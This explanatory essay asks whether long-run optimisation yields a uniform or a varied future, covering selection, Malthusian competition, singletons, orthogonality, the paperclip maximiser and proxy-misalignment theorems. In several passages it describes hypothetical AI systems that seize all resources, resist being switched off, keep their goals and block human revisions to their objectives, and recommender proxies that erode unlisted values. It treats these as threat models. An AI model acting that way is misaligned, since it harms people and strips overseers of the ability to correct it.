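# Does long-run optimisation end in a single objective or in a varied and valuable world?

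## What the question asks

Long-run optimisation is any process that keeps pushing the world towards states that score higher on some measure, with enough time and power to determine what becomes of most of the available matter. Natural selection is one such process, and a very capable machine pursuing a goal would be another. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for more than two decades about where such processes lead, particularly whether they end in a universe that contains only one kind of thing.

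The question contrasts two ways a galaxy could be filled. In one, machines have taken every planet apart to build computers. The computers plan the next wave of probes, which reach new stars and build more computers there, and nothing in the galaxy does anything else. In the other, thousands of societies live around different stars. Some are biological and some run on machines. They disagree about religion, art and how to bring up children. Most of their members are glad to be alive, and no society is taking over the others.

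### A varied world is not always a valuable one

The second galaxy is more varied than the first, and most people would say it is also better. Variety and value can occur separately, though it is easy to assume that one implies the other.

| | Valuable | Worthless |
|---|---|---|
| **Uniform** | Hedonium: matter in whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per unit of resources | Paperclips: nothing within reach but paperclips and the factories that make them |
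| **Varied** | A plural civilisation: many societies with different ways of life, whose members' lives go well | A teeming ecosystem of unconscious machines: endless kinds of complex device, and nobody there to experience anything |

People tend to forget the bottom right cell. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes a rich, technologically advanced society that is full of intricate structures, some of them smarter than anything alive today, but contains no being whose welfare matters.

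The column a world belongs in depends on what one thinks is good. The table is based on the assumption that nothing has value unless someone is there to experience it. Hedonium belongs on the left only if pleasure is what makes a future worth having, and someone who values variety for its own sake would move it. A future full of suffering would be worse than worthless and would need its own column.

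### Selection is not an agent

Either selection or an agent can do the optimising. In selection, a population changes because some types persist or copy themselves more than others, and nobody has to aim at the result. An agent has a goal and some picture of the world, and it picks actions because it expects them to serve the goal.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* makes a similar distinction. A search algorithm generates and scores many candidates, then outputs the best one it found. A heat-seeking missile has only one flight, so it cannot try every path and keep the best, and each correction matters. Demski counts natural selection as "selection" along with search algorithms, so his term is broader than the biologist's and can include algorithms written for a definite purpose. He also points out that each kind can occur inside the other. For example, a chess program steers through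 one real game by searching over many imagined moves, and natural selection, which has no aim, produced animals that steer.

Population geneticists mostly reject the idea that selection is an agent whose goal is to maximise fitness (roughly, success at leaving copies), and Birch explains why in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. A population's average fitness does climb to a peak in the simplest models, which assume a single gene locus, random mating, fitness differences that come only from survival, and fitness that does not depend on how common each type is. If any of these assumptions is relaxed, average fitness is no longer guaranteed to rise. Birch cites a two-locus model from 1964 in which it falls over time under selection alone.

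Matters are worse under frequency-dependent selection, where a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. A made-up population shows how. It contains sharers and grabbers, and *p* is the fraction of grabbers. A sharer leaves 3 − 2*p* offspring on average and a grabber leaves 4 − 2*p*. Grabbers do better by exactly one offspring whatever the mix, so they spread until nobody else remains. The population average, meanwhile, is

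(1 − *p*)(3 − 2*p*) + *p*(4 − 2*p*) = 3 − *p*,

which drops from 3 to 2 as they take over. Nothing went wrong with selection here. But an agent in charge of the same population, with the goal of as many offspring as possible, would have kept the grabbers out.

According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes between talking about organisms as if they had goals and talking about natural selection that way. Biologists often talk of a cactus as if it were trying to survive and had grown spines as a strategy. Okasha thinks this is usually fair, because the traits of the cactus evolved through their contribution to one overall end. He thinks that talking about selection itself as if it were trying to do something leads to confusion.

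The creatures that selection produces don't pursue fitness either. Human taste buds evolved when sugar and fat were scarce, and people now eat ice cream well past the point where it helps them to have children. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* to argue that organisms carry out the adaptations they inherited, whether or not those still help them reproduce. What organisms want can therefore differ from what selection favours, at least until selection catches up.

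So an argument about one process can fail for the other. An agent that wanted only paperclips could fill a galaxy with them if nobody stopped it. Among competitors, the same agent would probably lose, because the metal it used for paperclips would not be available for expansion, unless it delayed making them until the contest was over. Conversely, efficient replicators can take over a population even if no member cares about replication. Variety can also last for reasons unrelated to each other. Different environments may favour different types, or an agent in charge may like having many kinds of things.

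### Fitness and Malthusian conditions

A debate about the far future needs a broad definition of fitness, as the rate at which a type leaves copies or keeps control of resources in a given environment. The competitors might be firms, states or computer programs as well as animals. Philosophers of biology use a narrower definition. On the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* discusses at most length, *x* is fitter than *y* in an environment if *x* has a better than even propensity to leave more offspring there. Because this is only a propensity, a fitter animal can have bad luck and leave fewer offspring. If fitness meant the number of offspring an organism actually left, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing.

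Even this version needs amending. Suppose one organism has two offspring every year, and another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two a year, but over each pair of years the first line multiplies by four and the second only by three, so the steadier breeder's line grows faster. Philosophers have repeatedly added clauses to deal with such cases.

None of the definitions specifies what traits a fit thing has. Conscious, playful, generous beings are fit in some environments and unfit in others. "The fittest will win" is therefore compatible with every cell of the table.

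The answer depends heavily on how intense competition is. Under Malthusian conditions, a population grows until its resources can only just sustain it. The term comes from the economist Thomas Malthus (1766–1834), who argued that higher wages would lead workers to raise more children, until the extra workers drove wages down again. This has not happened for the past two hundred years, because output has grown faster than population. Bostrom doubts that this will last. A digital mind could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would need no childhood, so a population of such minds might double in days or less.

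Settling other stars would not relieve the pressure for long. Ships leaving in all directions at the speed of light would bring in resources at a rate that grows with the square of time, whereas unchecked copying makes the population grow exponentially. A population that doubles every day grows about 10³⁰-fold in a hundred days, while light covers less than a tenth of the distance to the nearest star. In practice, shortage would stop the growth long before that, as income fell until most minds could not afford another copy. Nobody would then have anything to spare, and a type of mind that spent resources on music would lose ground to one that did not.

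### One power at the top

"Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, able to prevent challenges to itself and to control the main features of its territory. His examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine without rivals, and a moral code that everybody follows and enforces on everybody else. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

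Singletons matter to this question because they combine the two kinds of process. A singleton can act as an agent and also set the terms of selection within its borders, for instance by taxing some types and subsidising others. Bostrom (2005) writes in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine in charge might even run evolutionary algorithms to increase diversity within its domain. The danger is that a bad singleton has no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or set it a better example. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

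### What a single agent would want

Two claims about agents do much of the work in arguments for a uniform future. Both come from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A mind could be very skilled in this sense and still want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

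Armstrong concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if read literally, and he defends a narrower version. An agent that most wants to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. Armstrong therefore claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of manageable complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. This claim concerns which minds are possible, not how likely anyone is to build them. Armstrong also expressly sets aside how an agent's goals might change as it grows more capable.

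Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Whatever an agent wants, it is more likely to get it if it survives and keeps the same goal. Better reasoning, better technology, and more matter and energy also help. Bostrom allows exceptions to each of these. For example, an agent might change its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner.

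Together, the two claims lead to the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) imagines a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It need not hate people to be a danger to them, since they are made of matter it could use and might try to switch it off. The paperclip maximiser is the standard example of a single-objective maximiser, a system that uses all available resources to increase one measure.

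The picture also depends on there being no rivals. Bostrom himself warns that other powerful agents complicate the convergent reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands.

### Why computation is the usual candidate

Paperclips are a deliberately silly goal. People who try to say seriously what a uniform universe would consist of usually settle on computronium. JoshuaFox's Alignment Forum wiki entry, *Computronium*, describes it as the arrangement of a given amount of matter that makes the best possible computer.

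A few goals consist almost entirely of computation. An agent that wants more digits of pi, or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem about prime numbers), would have an obvious use for every processor it could build. For most other goals computation is a means, and a very general one, because more of it lets a mind think faster and for longer, and make better plans. Bostrom applies this argument even to cases where it looks absurd. An agent that cared only about its home planet would still have a reason to harvest distant stars, since it could use them to compute better ways of running the planet and to build defences around it. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use ever more equipment to check that there were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if acquiring resources had no downside and the agent had no better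 use for them, it would keep checking.

How easily an agent can acquire resources matters to this argument. Bostrom expects distant resources to become far easier to acquire once an agent can build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves from local materials, because a single successful launch could then start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe.

JoshuaFox notes that the reasoning holds only as long as building computers does not get in the way of the goal. A paperclip maximiser would want computronium while it was planning and expanding, but at some point it would melt the computers down for wire. It is therefore much safer to predict that computation will be an intermediate stage than that it will be the final one.

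A galaxy of identical processors could still be valuable, and even varied in the ways that matter. The processors could be running a billion different civilisations, one blissful experience a billion times, or nothing but plans for the next launch. The hardware would look the same from outside in all three cases, but each case belongs in a different cell of the table.

### Five positions

People who have thought about where all this ends have mostly taken one of five views.

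- Competition strips away whatever does not help to win, and consciousness and play may be among the losses.
- One mind with a fixed goal and no rivals would remake everything within its reach to suit that goal, and so make everything alike.
- The goal that wins in the end is intelligence itself, because minds that seek more of it outdo minds that seek anything else.
- Competition rewards cooperation, and tends to produce beings with values that humans would recognise as their own.
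- Agents who care about other things can deliberately copy the strategies of their most ruthless competitors, or bring the competition to an end, and keep what they care about either way.

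## The view that competition strips away whatever does not help to win

A firm can spend its profits on another factory or on a handsome lobby, and a country can spend its taxes on harbours or on opera. Some people think such choices are possible only while competition is mild. If one competitor puts all its resources into growth while its rival spends some on things like opera, the first will eventually own almost everything, and very little will be spent on anything except growth.

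### The argument in steps

Writers give different versions of the argument, but most of them share a skeleton.

1. Competitors differ in how much they spend on anything other than winning.
2. The differences last, because offspring and copies inherit them or because losers imitate winners.
3. Resources are limited, so whatever one competitor takes is no longer there for the others.
4. Competitors who put more into growth get more resources, which they can put into growth as well.
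5. Those who spend on other things therefore hold a smaller and smaller share, and the things they spent on become rare.

Step 4 makes small differences matter. Suppose two lineages start out equal. One grows at 3% a year. The other is just as capable but spends part of its income on festivals, so it grows at 2%. With continuous growth, the ratio between them after 1,000 years is

e³⁰ ÷ e²⁰ = e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000.

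(Adding the growth once a year gives about 17,300.)

By this point the festival-goers' wealth has grown about 485 million-fold, and they have fallen behind only as a share of the total. But suppose space is scarce, with room for only two million people, half from each lineage at the start, and the faster lineage keeps the same relative advantage. The number of festival-goers then falls, eventually by about 1% a year. About ninety remain after 1,000 years, and one after about 1,450.

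Minds that can copy themselves could get there much sooner. If one type doubled every 24 hours and another every 25, and crowding then cut both by the same proportion, the ratio of the first type to the second would reach 22,000 in just under a year.

The fast growers do not have to be ruthless or want the festivals to end. Even if they begin as one person in a million, the same result arrives about 1,400 years later.

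### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom wrote *The Future of Human Evolution* against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced more and more complexity, knowledge and consciousness, so we can trust it to go on doing so. He thinks the record is weak evidence for this. Even if life died out before producing intelligent observers on 99.9% of the planets where it began, the observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long history of progress. And even if past progress was inevitable, it might not continue. He gives two scenarios in which complexity keeps increasing but everything worth having disappears.

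The first scenario begins with uploads, which are digital minds made by scanning human brains. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to separate a mind into modules and to connect modules from different minds. Modules become standardised because those that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more. Uploads start to rent modules, first for arithmetic when they do their accounts, then for language, and finally an executive module that reads their goals and runs their lives for them. Some prefer to do these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The end result may be a busy economy of modules with no conscious subject.

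Bostrom admits that the process might stop well short of this. A mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit a particular executive module, so that the most efficient bundle is about the size of a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident that the process would stop there. Human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy skills at will or exchange large amounts of data with one another.

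Bostrom compares the successors of human minds to corporations. A corporation is very complex, but most people assume that it has no feelings beyond those of its members, and they have no qualms about dissolving it if it benefits nobody. An economy of modules could contain anything from single modules to vast colonies, so it is an example of the varied but worthless world. Bostrom objects to machines replacing biological humans only if the machines experience nothing.

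In the second scenario the workers remain conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, love, games, art, sport and conversation give human life much of its meaning, and humans enjoy them because the dispositions behind them were once adaptive. In future, competition might instead favour endless repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

Constant work need not be joyless, however. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns against imagining oneself in the worker's place. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but that doesn't settle how a different kind of mind would feel. A world of contented workers who did nothing else would still lack friendship and music, and whether it was a bad world would depend on whether pleasure alone is enough to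 make a world good.

Bostrom argues that if evolution, left alone, leads to either scenario, only a singleton that controls evolution would prevent that outcome in the long run. He says he is not predicting either scenario, and thinks we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution leads there.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which agents could be outcompeted. Agents who keep their consciousness and their hobbies, whom he calls eudaemonic agents, might lose everything they own and die out. Or they might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. He doubts that they could hold on to their property for ever. Even if they could, he would count the result as a disaster, because others would have used up matter and sunlight that could have supported more lives like theirs.

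He also does not think that the less efficient side must lose every war. Unlike weeds, advanced agents could sign treaties, and they might even prove by mind-scanning that they will never change sides. Some eudaemonic agents could therefore join a winning coalition on good terms and be safe afterwards.

### Hanson's race to the stars

The economist Robin Hanson had already modelled one such contest mathematically in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Colonists send out "seeds", ships that can start a colony. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows there, and launches seeds of its own. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to a place no one has reached. Colonists have varied or changeable values, and each colony decides for itself when to launch and how fast and how far to fly.

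Let *R* be the resources a colony has built up when it launches, after fixed costs. Let *C* be the cost of one seed, and *A* the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. The expected number of survivors is then

*G* = *R* ÷ (*C* × *A*).

A colony that waits longer has a larger *R*. Faster ships raise *C*, and longer journeys raise *A*.

At the very front of the wave, *G* has to equal 1. If it were 2, each colony would found two more on average. Some colonists could then leave earlier or fly farther, found fewer colonies, and still not die out. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This would repeat until the front was moving so fast that each colony only just replaced itself.

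Colonies at the front can therefore grow enormously without increasing in number. If only one ship in a million survives the trip, a colony that launches a million ships leaves one successor. In the model, halving the death rate per light-year would let one ship in a thousand survive the same trip, so colonists would put up to a thousand times as many resources into each ship to make it that much tougher. The first settlers' goals make little difference, as long as values vary or change enough for selection to act on them, because settlers who prefer to stay and enjoy a planet fall behind the front.

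Although the colonists all want much the same thing, they leave most of the matter they pass as it was. Hanson compares the wave of colonisation to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and then leave, because collecting most of a star's light, or mining the star itself, may take too long to be worthwhile. The few who fall behind hurry to catch up and do not stay to build a lasting civilisation.

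Hanson suggests that a wave of this kind might already have passed our region. He cites a survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun, which found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light. This is compatible with his model but hardly supports it, because, as he says, the sky also looks as we would expect if colonising civilisations almost never arise.

Hanson discussed the model on a mailing list while developing it. One participant, Wei Dai, asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, which could leave their interiors fairly undisturbed. Hanson (1998) replied that he doubted this would last very long, but that someone would have to model it to find out. When Dai also raised the possibility of enforcing property rights, Hanson answered that colonists at the front already travel at the highest sustainable speed, so the resources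 needed to catch someone who has got ahead rise roughly exponentially with the size of the lead.

A more damaging objection is that selection may have too little time to work. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops with a plan in which ships travel very long distances and settle the universe in few generations. The founders' values might then survive simply because they got everywhere first. An advantage of 1% per generation compounds to only about 10% over ten generations, which is not nearly enough to decide what the universe is like.

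Hanson acknowledges that his analysis leaves out slower waves of colonists with quite different preferences, who could live on what the first wave ignored. If a second wave from the same origin moved at 79% of the first one's speed, it would have reached about half the volume. A single type could then occupy the front while other types lived in a good part of the settled universe.

### Alexander's rats

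Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) applies the argument to everyday life. Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Alexander uses the name for situations where people follow their own incentives and everyone ends up worse off. He gives fourteen examples, including arms races, cancer, corporate welfare and bad statistics in science.

In one example, a few rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. They breed until the island can support no more of them, and after that some rats in each generation starve. One group gives up art and spends the time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members starve, so it grows at the expense of the rest, and eventually no rat makes art. A group that tried to revive art would die out. The same happens to rats who limit their families to prevent overcrowding, or who try to save food for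 later.

Alexander sees a common pattern here. Competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Once they have all done so, the advantage cancels out, but they don't get back what they gave up.

He knows that the world is not like the island and offers four explanations. There may be more resources than the population can yet use. Cruelty may be inefficient, as when exhausted workers produce less. Competitors may have to please people to win, as firms please customers and politicians please voters. And people can coordinate, for example by passing laws.

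Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three. Coffee growers, for example, have to satisfy the people who drink their coffee and the people who pick it. But if they find a pesticide that raises yields and, unknown to drinkers, makes them ill, competition pushes the growers to use it. If someone invents a machine that picks coffee more cheaply, the growers no longer need to satisfy the pickers.

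### Has it happened so far?

In his reply, *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the fourteen examples and finds that most do not end as badly as the theory implies. Most people die of something other than cancer. Foragers never died out completely, and farming eventually turned out well. Countries mostly keep their military budgets to a reasonable share of the economy, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. Mowshowitz also suspects that giving up everything one values is rarely efficient, and that people often do it to be seen doing it. He says he has not yet justified this last claim.

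His follow-up post, *Perfect Competition*, accepts the mathematical argument that perfect competition would destroy all value outside the contest, but concludes that competition must be imperfect because value remains. Few real markets meet economists' definition of perfect competition, which requires very many buyers and sellers, identical goods, full information, and no costs of entry or transport. Sellers in a perfectly competitive market can charge only what production costs them, so they have nothing left over.

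This is a good answer to people who think everything is about to be ruined, who are Mowshowitz's intended readers. It doesn't answer the compounding argument, which requires only a small advantage that lasts. The festival-goers in the example could keep holding festivals for centuries. Mowshowitz concedes that his reassurance would fail against a very powerful AI or any other optimiser of that strength.

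Hanson has also replied to Alexander, more optimistically than his own model might suggest. He argues that competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years, and animals with brains for at least half a billion, yet those animals and the humans who followed seem on average to have had lives worth living. He regards this as evidence that competition does not destroy all value. He gives no argument that the animals' lives were worth living, which is far from obvious because most animals die young.

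Hanson's deeper disagreement with Alexander is about what would count as a loss. He accepts much of the mechanism, since he expects competition to go on changing what our descendants want and predicts that they will come to value reproduction directly. But he can accept a fair amount of this change. He would not think it terrible if people one day communicated by text and mostly lost interest in music, and certainly not terrible enough to justify the risk of putting one AI in charge of everything. His reply will do little to reassure someone who thinks that music matters whether or not anyone still wants it.

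Bostrom and Alexander answer appeals to the historical record by arguing that the present is unusual. Hanson agrees and calls our era a "dreamtime" of exceptional wealth. Bostrom thinks that output has outgrown population partly because human desires have not adapted to modern conditions. Anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does.

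Selection could correct this over time. People might evolve a direct wish for offspring or a dislike of contraception, or a culture with large families might spread faster than genes could. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control. The average Hutterite woman has nine children, and the sect has grown even though many members leave. He writes that if society stayed exactly as it is now, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated".

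Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) extends this argument from wealth to human nature. Sotala argues that some human limitations protect us. For instance, nobody can yet hand over all their thinking to unconscious programs, so nobody has had to compete with people who have. He also fears that AI systems that ignore human life and property could outcompete systems built to protect both, much as stripped-down RNA molecules replicated faster than longer ones in a laboratory experiment. If he is right, we can learn little from the past about competitors who can redesign themselves.

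But wealth cannot be the whole explanation for art and play. Mowshowitz points out that life contained many good things even before people escaped Malthusian conditions. Bostrom agrees that humans in the ice ages of the Pleistocene already did many apparently useless things, such as dancing and joking. Unlike Alexander's rats, humans kept their art through long periods of scarcity. Either it used very few resources or it helped them in some way, perhaps by advertising their health and intelligence. This is evidence against the idea that scarcity alone eliminates such things, but it doesn't show whether they would survive among minds that can remove any habit they no longer need.

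### What the argument cannot do without

The argument works only if the valued thing is a net disadvantage. Suppose the festivals made people trust one another, and the extra trade raised growth by two percentage points. The festival-goers would then grow at 4%, and compounding would spread festivals everywhere. The argument that competition would eliminate consciousness is weakest on this point, because nobody knows whether a mind could do the same work with fewer resources if it weren't conscious.

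The same lineage must also keep the advantage. If the two lineages exchanged growth rates every century, they would be level after 1,000 years. A type that does best on empty frontiers may do badly in crowded cities, so a changing world could keep shifting the advantage from one type to another. Selection does not have to favour growth, either. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who argued in 1984 that the huge distances between stars would confine each civilisation to limited resources. Only those that gave up material growth would survive, and the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". His conclusion fails if even one growing civilisation manages to spread. He and Hanson both reason from selection, but they disagree about how easily a civilisation can spread to other stars.

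Selection also requires people to resemble their predecessors closely enough. Suppose that each year some members of the 3% lineage take up festivals, and nobody moves the other way. If just under 1% of them do so, the lineage's advantage disappears. If half of one per cent do, the two ways of life settle at roughly equal shares. So even a small flow of converts can preserve what selection would otherwise remove. Copying can reduce that flow, since a digital mind can check that its copy is exact, and exact copies don't rebel against their parents. But Bostrom notes that learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules could still change a mind's character in ways that are hard to predict. These changes could produce ruthless competitors as well as festival-goers.

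Without scarcity, the slower type's share of the total shrinks, but it may still grow richer. Bostrom calls even this a disaster, but it is much milder than extinction, and someone who cared only that some good lives continued might not mind it.

Finally, the argument requires that nobody can change the rules. In the example, a government that taxed growth and subsidised festivals could reverse the result by transferring little more than half a percentage point from one lineage to the other. Hanson (2008) likewise thinks the mix of reckless and careful settlers in space depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Coordination in nature is only local. Genes cooperate within a body and animals within a group, but they compete above that level. Hanson thinks this is why biologists can predict so much from selection alone.

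## The view that one mind with a fixed goal would make everything alike

Bostrom's remedy for runaway competition is a singleton, a single authority with no rivals, which could protect music and festivals by law. But the mind in charge might care about neither. If it had one fixed goal, it could make the world uniform even without competition forcing anyone to give anything up.

The paperclip maximiser is the familiar example, and it is easy to accept the story without asking why the mind makes only paperclips. Power can't be the whole reason, because a powerful mind could make anything it liked. Most of the explanation lies in the shape of its goal. (The goal also has to stay fixed, and the philosopher Nick Land denies that it would.)

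### Why a maximiser picks one use

Suppose a mind has 100 units of resources to divide among three uses and wants the largest possible total value. A unit is worth 1.00 in the first use, 0.99 in the second and 0.98 in the third. If the values simply add up, so that the hundredth unit in a use is worth as much as the first unit, the mind should put all 100 units into the first use. Moving a unit there from the second use gains 0.01, however much the first use already has. The total is then 100, compared with 99 for an even split, so the mind gives up two of the three things it values for a gain of about 1%.

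Now let the returns diminish. Suppose *x* units in a use with weight *w* are worth *w*√*x*. The next unit is then worth about

*w* ÷ (2√*x*),

which is very large when a use has almost nothing and falls as the use grows. The mind does best when the next unit would be worth the same everywhere, and this happens when it divides resources in proportion to the squares of the weights: 1, 0.9801 and 0.9604. The split is about 34, 33 and 33. The total is 17.1, while putting everything into the first use would score only 10.

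The two minds have the same resources and rank the three uses in the same order. If both had a million times as much, the first would still choose one use and the second would still divide its resources almost equally. Even slightly diminishing returns would lead to a division. If value grew as the 0.99th power of resources, which is very nearly a straight line, the split would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent.

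The amount of resources a mind has does matter when the value of different things it wants diminishes at different rates. A mind might value *x* units of garden at 10√*x* and each unit of computers at 1. It would give the first 25 units of resources to gardens, because beyond that point another unit of garden adds less than 1, and the rest to computers. With 100 units, a quarter of its world is garden. With a billion units, the gardens are no bigger and almost everything is computers. Such a mind would seem to have broad interests while it had few resources.

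Diminishing returns can also lead to uniformity on a larger scale. If the mind scores each planet separately and adds up the scores, every planet gets the same mixture of 34, 33 and 33. The planets will differ only if the mind values a second planet of the same kind less than the first.

### A mind that lacks only boredom

Human beings have something like this built in, because they get bored. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) imagines a mind that has almost all of human morality and lacks only boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. In the allocation example, it would value each repeat as much as the original, so the best experience would get every unit. If each repeat were worth half as much as the one before, a new experience worth 0.99 would easily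 beat repeating one worth 1.00.

Yudkowsky argues that not every capable mind would get bored, even if boredom evolved because it is useful. His argument relies on the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. An agent that doesn't know which option is best has to try several, but each trial uses time it could have spent on the best option found so far. Once it has little left to learn, it should stop looking. A mind with a thousand experiences to sample, one a day, and a billion days ahead of it would finish within three years and repeat the best one for the remaining 99.9999% of its time. Yudkowsky thinks the vast majority of possible maximisers would behave roughly this way. Humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, which he regards as a peculiarity of how they evolved.

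His answer works for a fixed list of options, but nobody knows how many worthwhile experiences there are. If the options keep changing, or if there are always better ones left to find, exploring stays useful, and a mind could keep trying new things for a very long time even if it didn't enjoy novelty.

Yudkowsky gives two further cases. One mind has the feelings that humans most enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Another mind makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He isn't sure the second case is possible. If it is, the discoveries could be endlessly varied in a world he considers worthless. His essay is therefore mainly about the loss of value, which sometimes brings uniformity with it. He calls value fragile because losing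 any one of several components would ruin the future, though he does not claim this of every component.

His companion post, *In Praise of Boredom*, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities he would rank highest. He calls making such a list a fool's errand, but thinks that losing any of the three would lose most of the expected value of the future. He adds that if aliens had independently evolved just these few qualities, we might want to be friends with them. This is a significant concession, because if a few general traits are enough for friendship, a mind could differ from us in most of its values and still create something we would be glad of.

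Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of incomprehensible beings who trade unimaginable goods, but he doesn't think it would come about unless some mind that valued such a galaxy worked to create it. He accepts that natural selection produced creatures that love music without valuing anything, and he calls evolution's stupidity "morally miraculous". But a mind in complete control would have little reason to let the same accident happen again, since newly evolved creatures would use matter it wanted for something else.

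### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Yudkowsky argues from imagined minds, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about a similar problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person wants more of each of several features of the world but can describe only some of them to the robot that does all the work. The robot's goal is a proxy, a stand-in for what the person wants, and depends only on the described features. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses some of them up. Each feature also has a floor below which it cannot fall.

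Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. The proof is short. Suppose that parks are missing from the proxy and the final state still contains some parkland above the minimum. The robot could raise its score by removing a little of it and spending the freed resources on something in its goal, so the state was not final. The robot removes parks only because they use resources it can spend on its goal.

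Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this is not surprising, and that the final state may not even be bad. Their second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. Choose any level of welfare, however low. Whichever features the proxy includes, the person ends up at or below that level, provided that two conditions hold:

- Extreme trade-offs are bad. If one pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of feasible states that give the person at least a certain utility must be compact (closed and bounded) for every level of utility.
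- At least one feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for example, if the person's utility and total resource use are both sums over separate features, each further unit of a feature uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the person's benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as a feature grows. Diminishing returns like these protect variety when they are part of the mind's goal, but when they are only in the person's utility, they make a lopsided world worse for the person.

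The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their utility is the sum of the scores on these four goals, and the squares of the scores can total at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure.

Suppose the site starts with scores of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the recommender shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with all four scores at 5. A designer would be pleased with this result. But the recommender's own score is still rising, so it continues until revenue and engagement are each at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

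This is a loss but hardly a catastrophe, because the scores here can't go below zero. The harm depends on how far the neglected features can fall. Without that limit, a community's well-being could fall far below zero if making people miserable helped the recommender meet its objective.

The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes, that it always rewards more of the features it includes, and that the robot optimises it as far as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. If the robot holds every feature the proxy omits at its starting level, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, but it is hard to protect a huge number of features that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the proxy so that it always covers whatever currently matters most. This is guaranteed to help, up to a point, if the robot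 doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't obstruct the revisions. A singleton would probably obstruct them, since Bostrom expects almost any agent to try to keep its present goal as a means of achieving it.

Later work found that a proxy can fail even when it leaves nothing out. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy's only error is to give a stepping stone on the way to the real goal one-twentieth of the goal's reward. After reaching the goal, an agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If, for example, it earned *M* at the goal and nothing for the next 99 steps, it would average *M*/100 per step. It earns *M*/20 per step by staying on the stepping stone, so it never moves on.

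This matters for the idea of a universe full of computers, because a mind that valued computation mostly as a tool, and very slightly for its own sake, might never use it as a tool. The example was designed so that a small error would cause a large loss, so it doesn't show how often such errors would matter. We also can't learn from any of these models whether training gives real AI systems goals of this kind.

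### Varied means to a uniform end

A paperclip maximiser's territory would look varied for a long time. The mind would need mines, power stations and ships, and different machinery for different kinds of star. It would also need science, because it could not know the best way to make paperclips until it understood physics.

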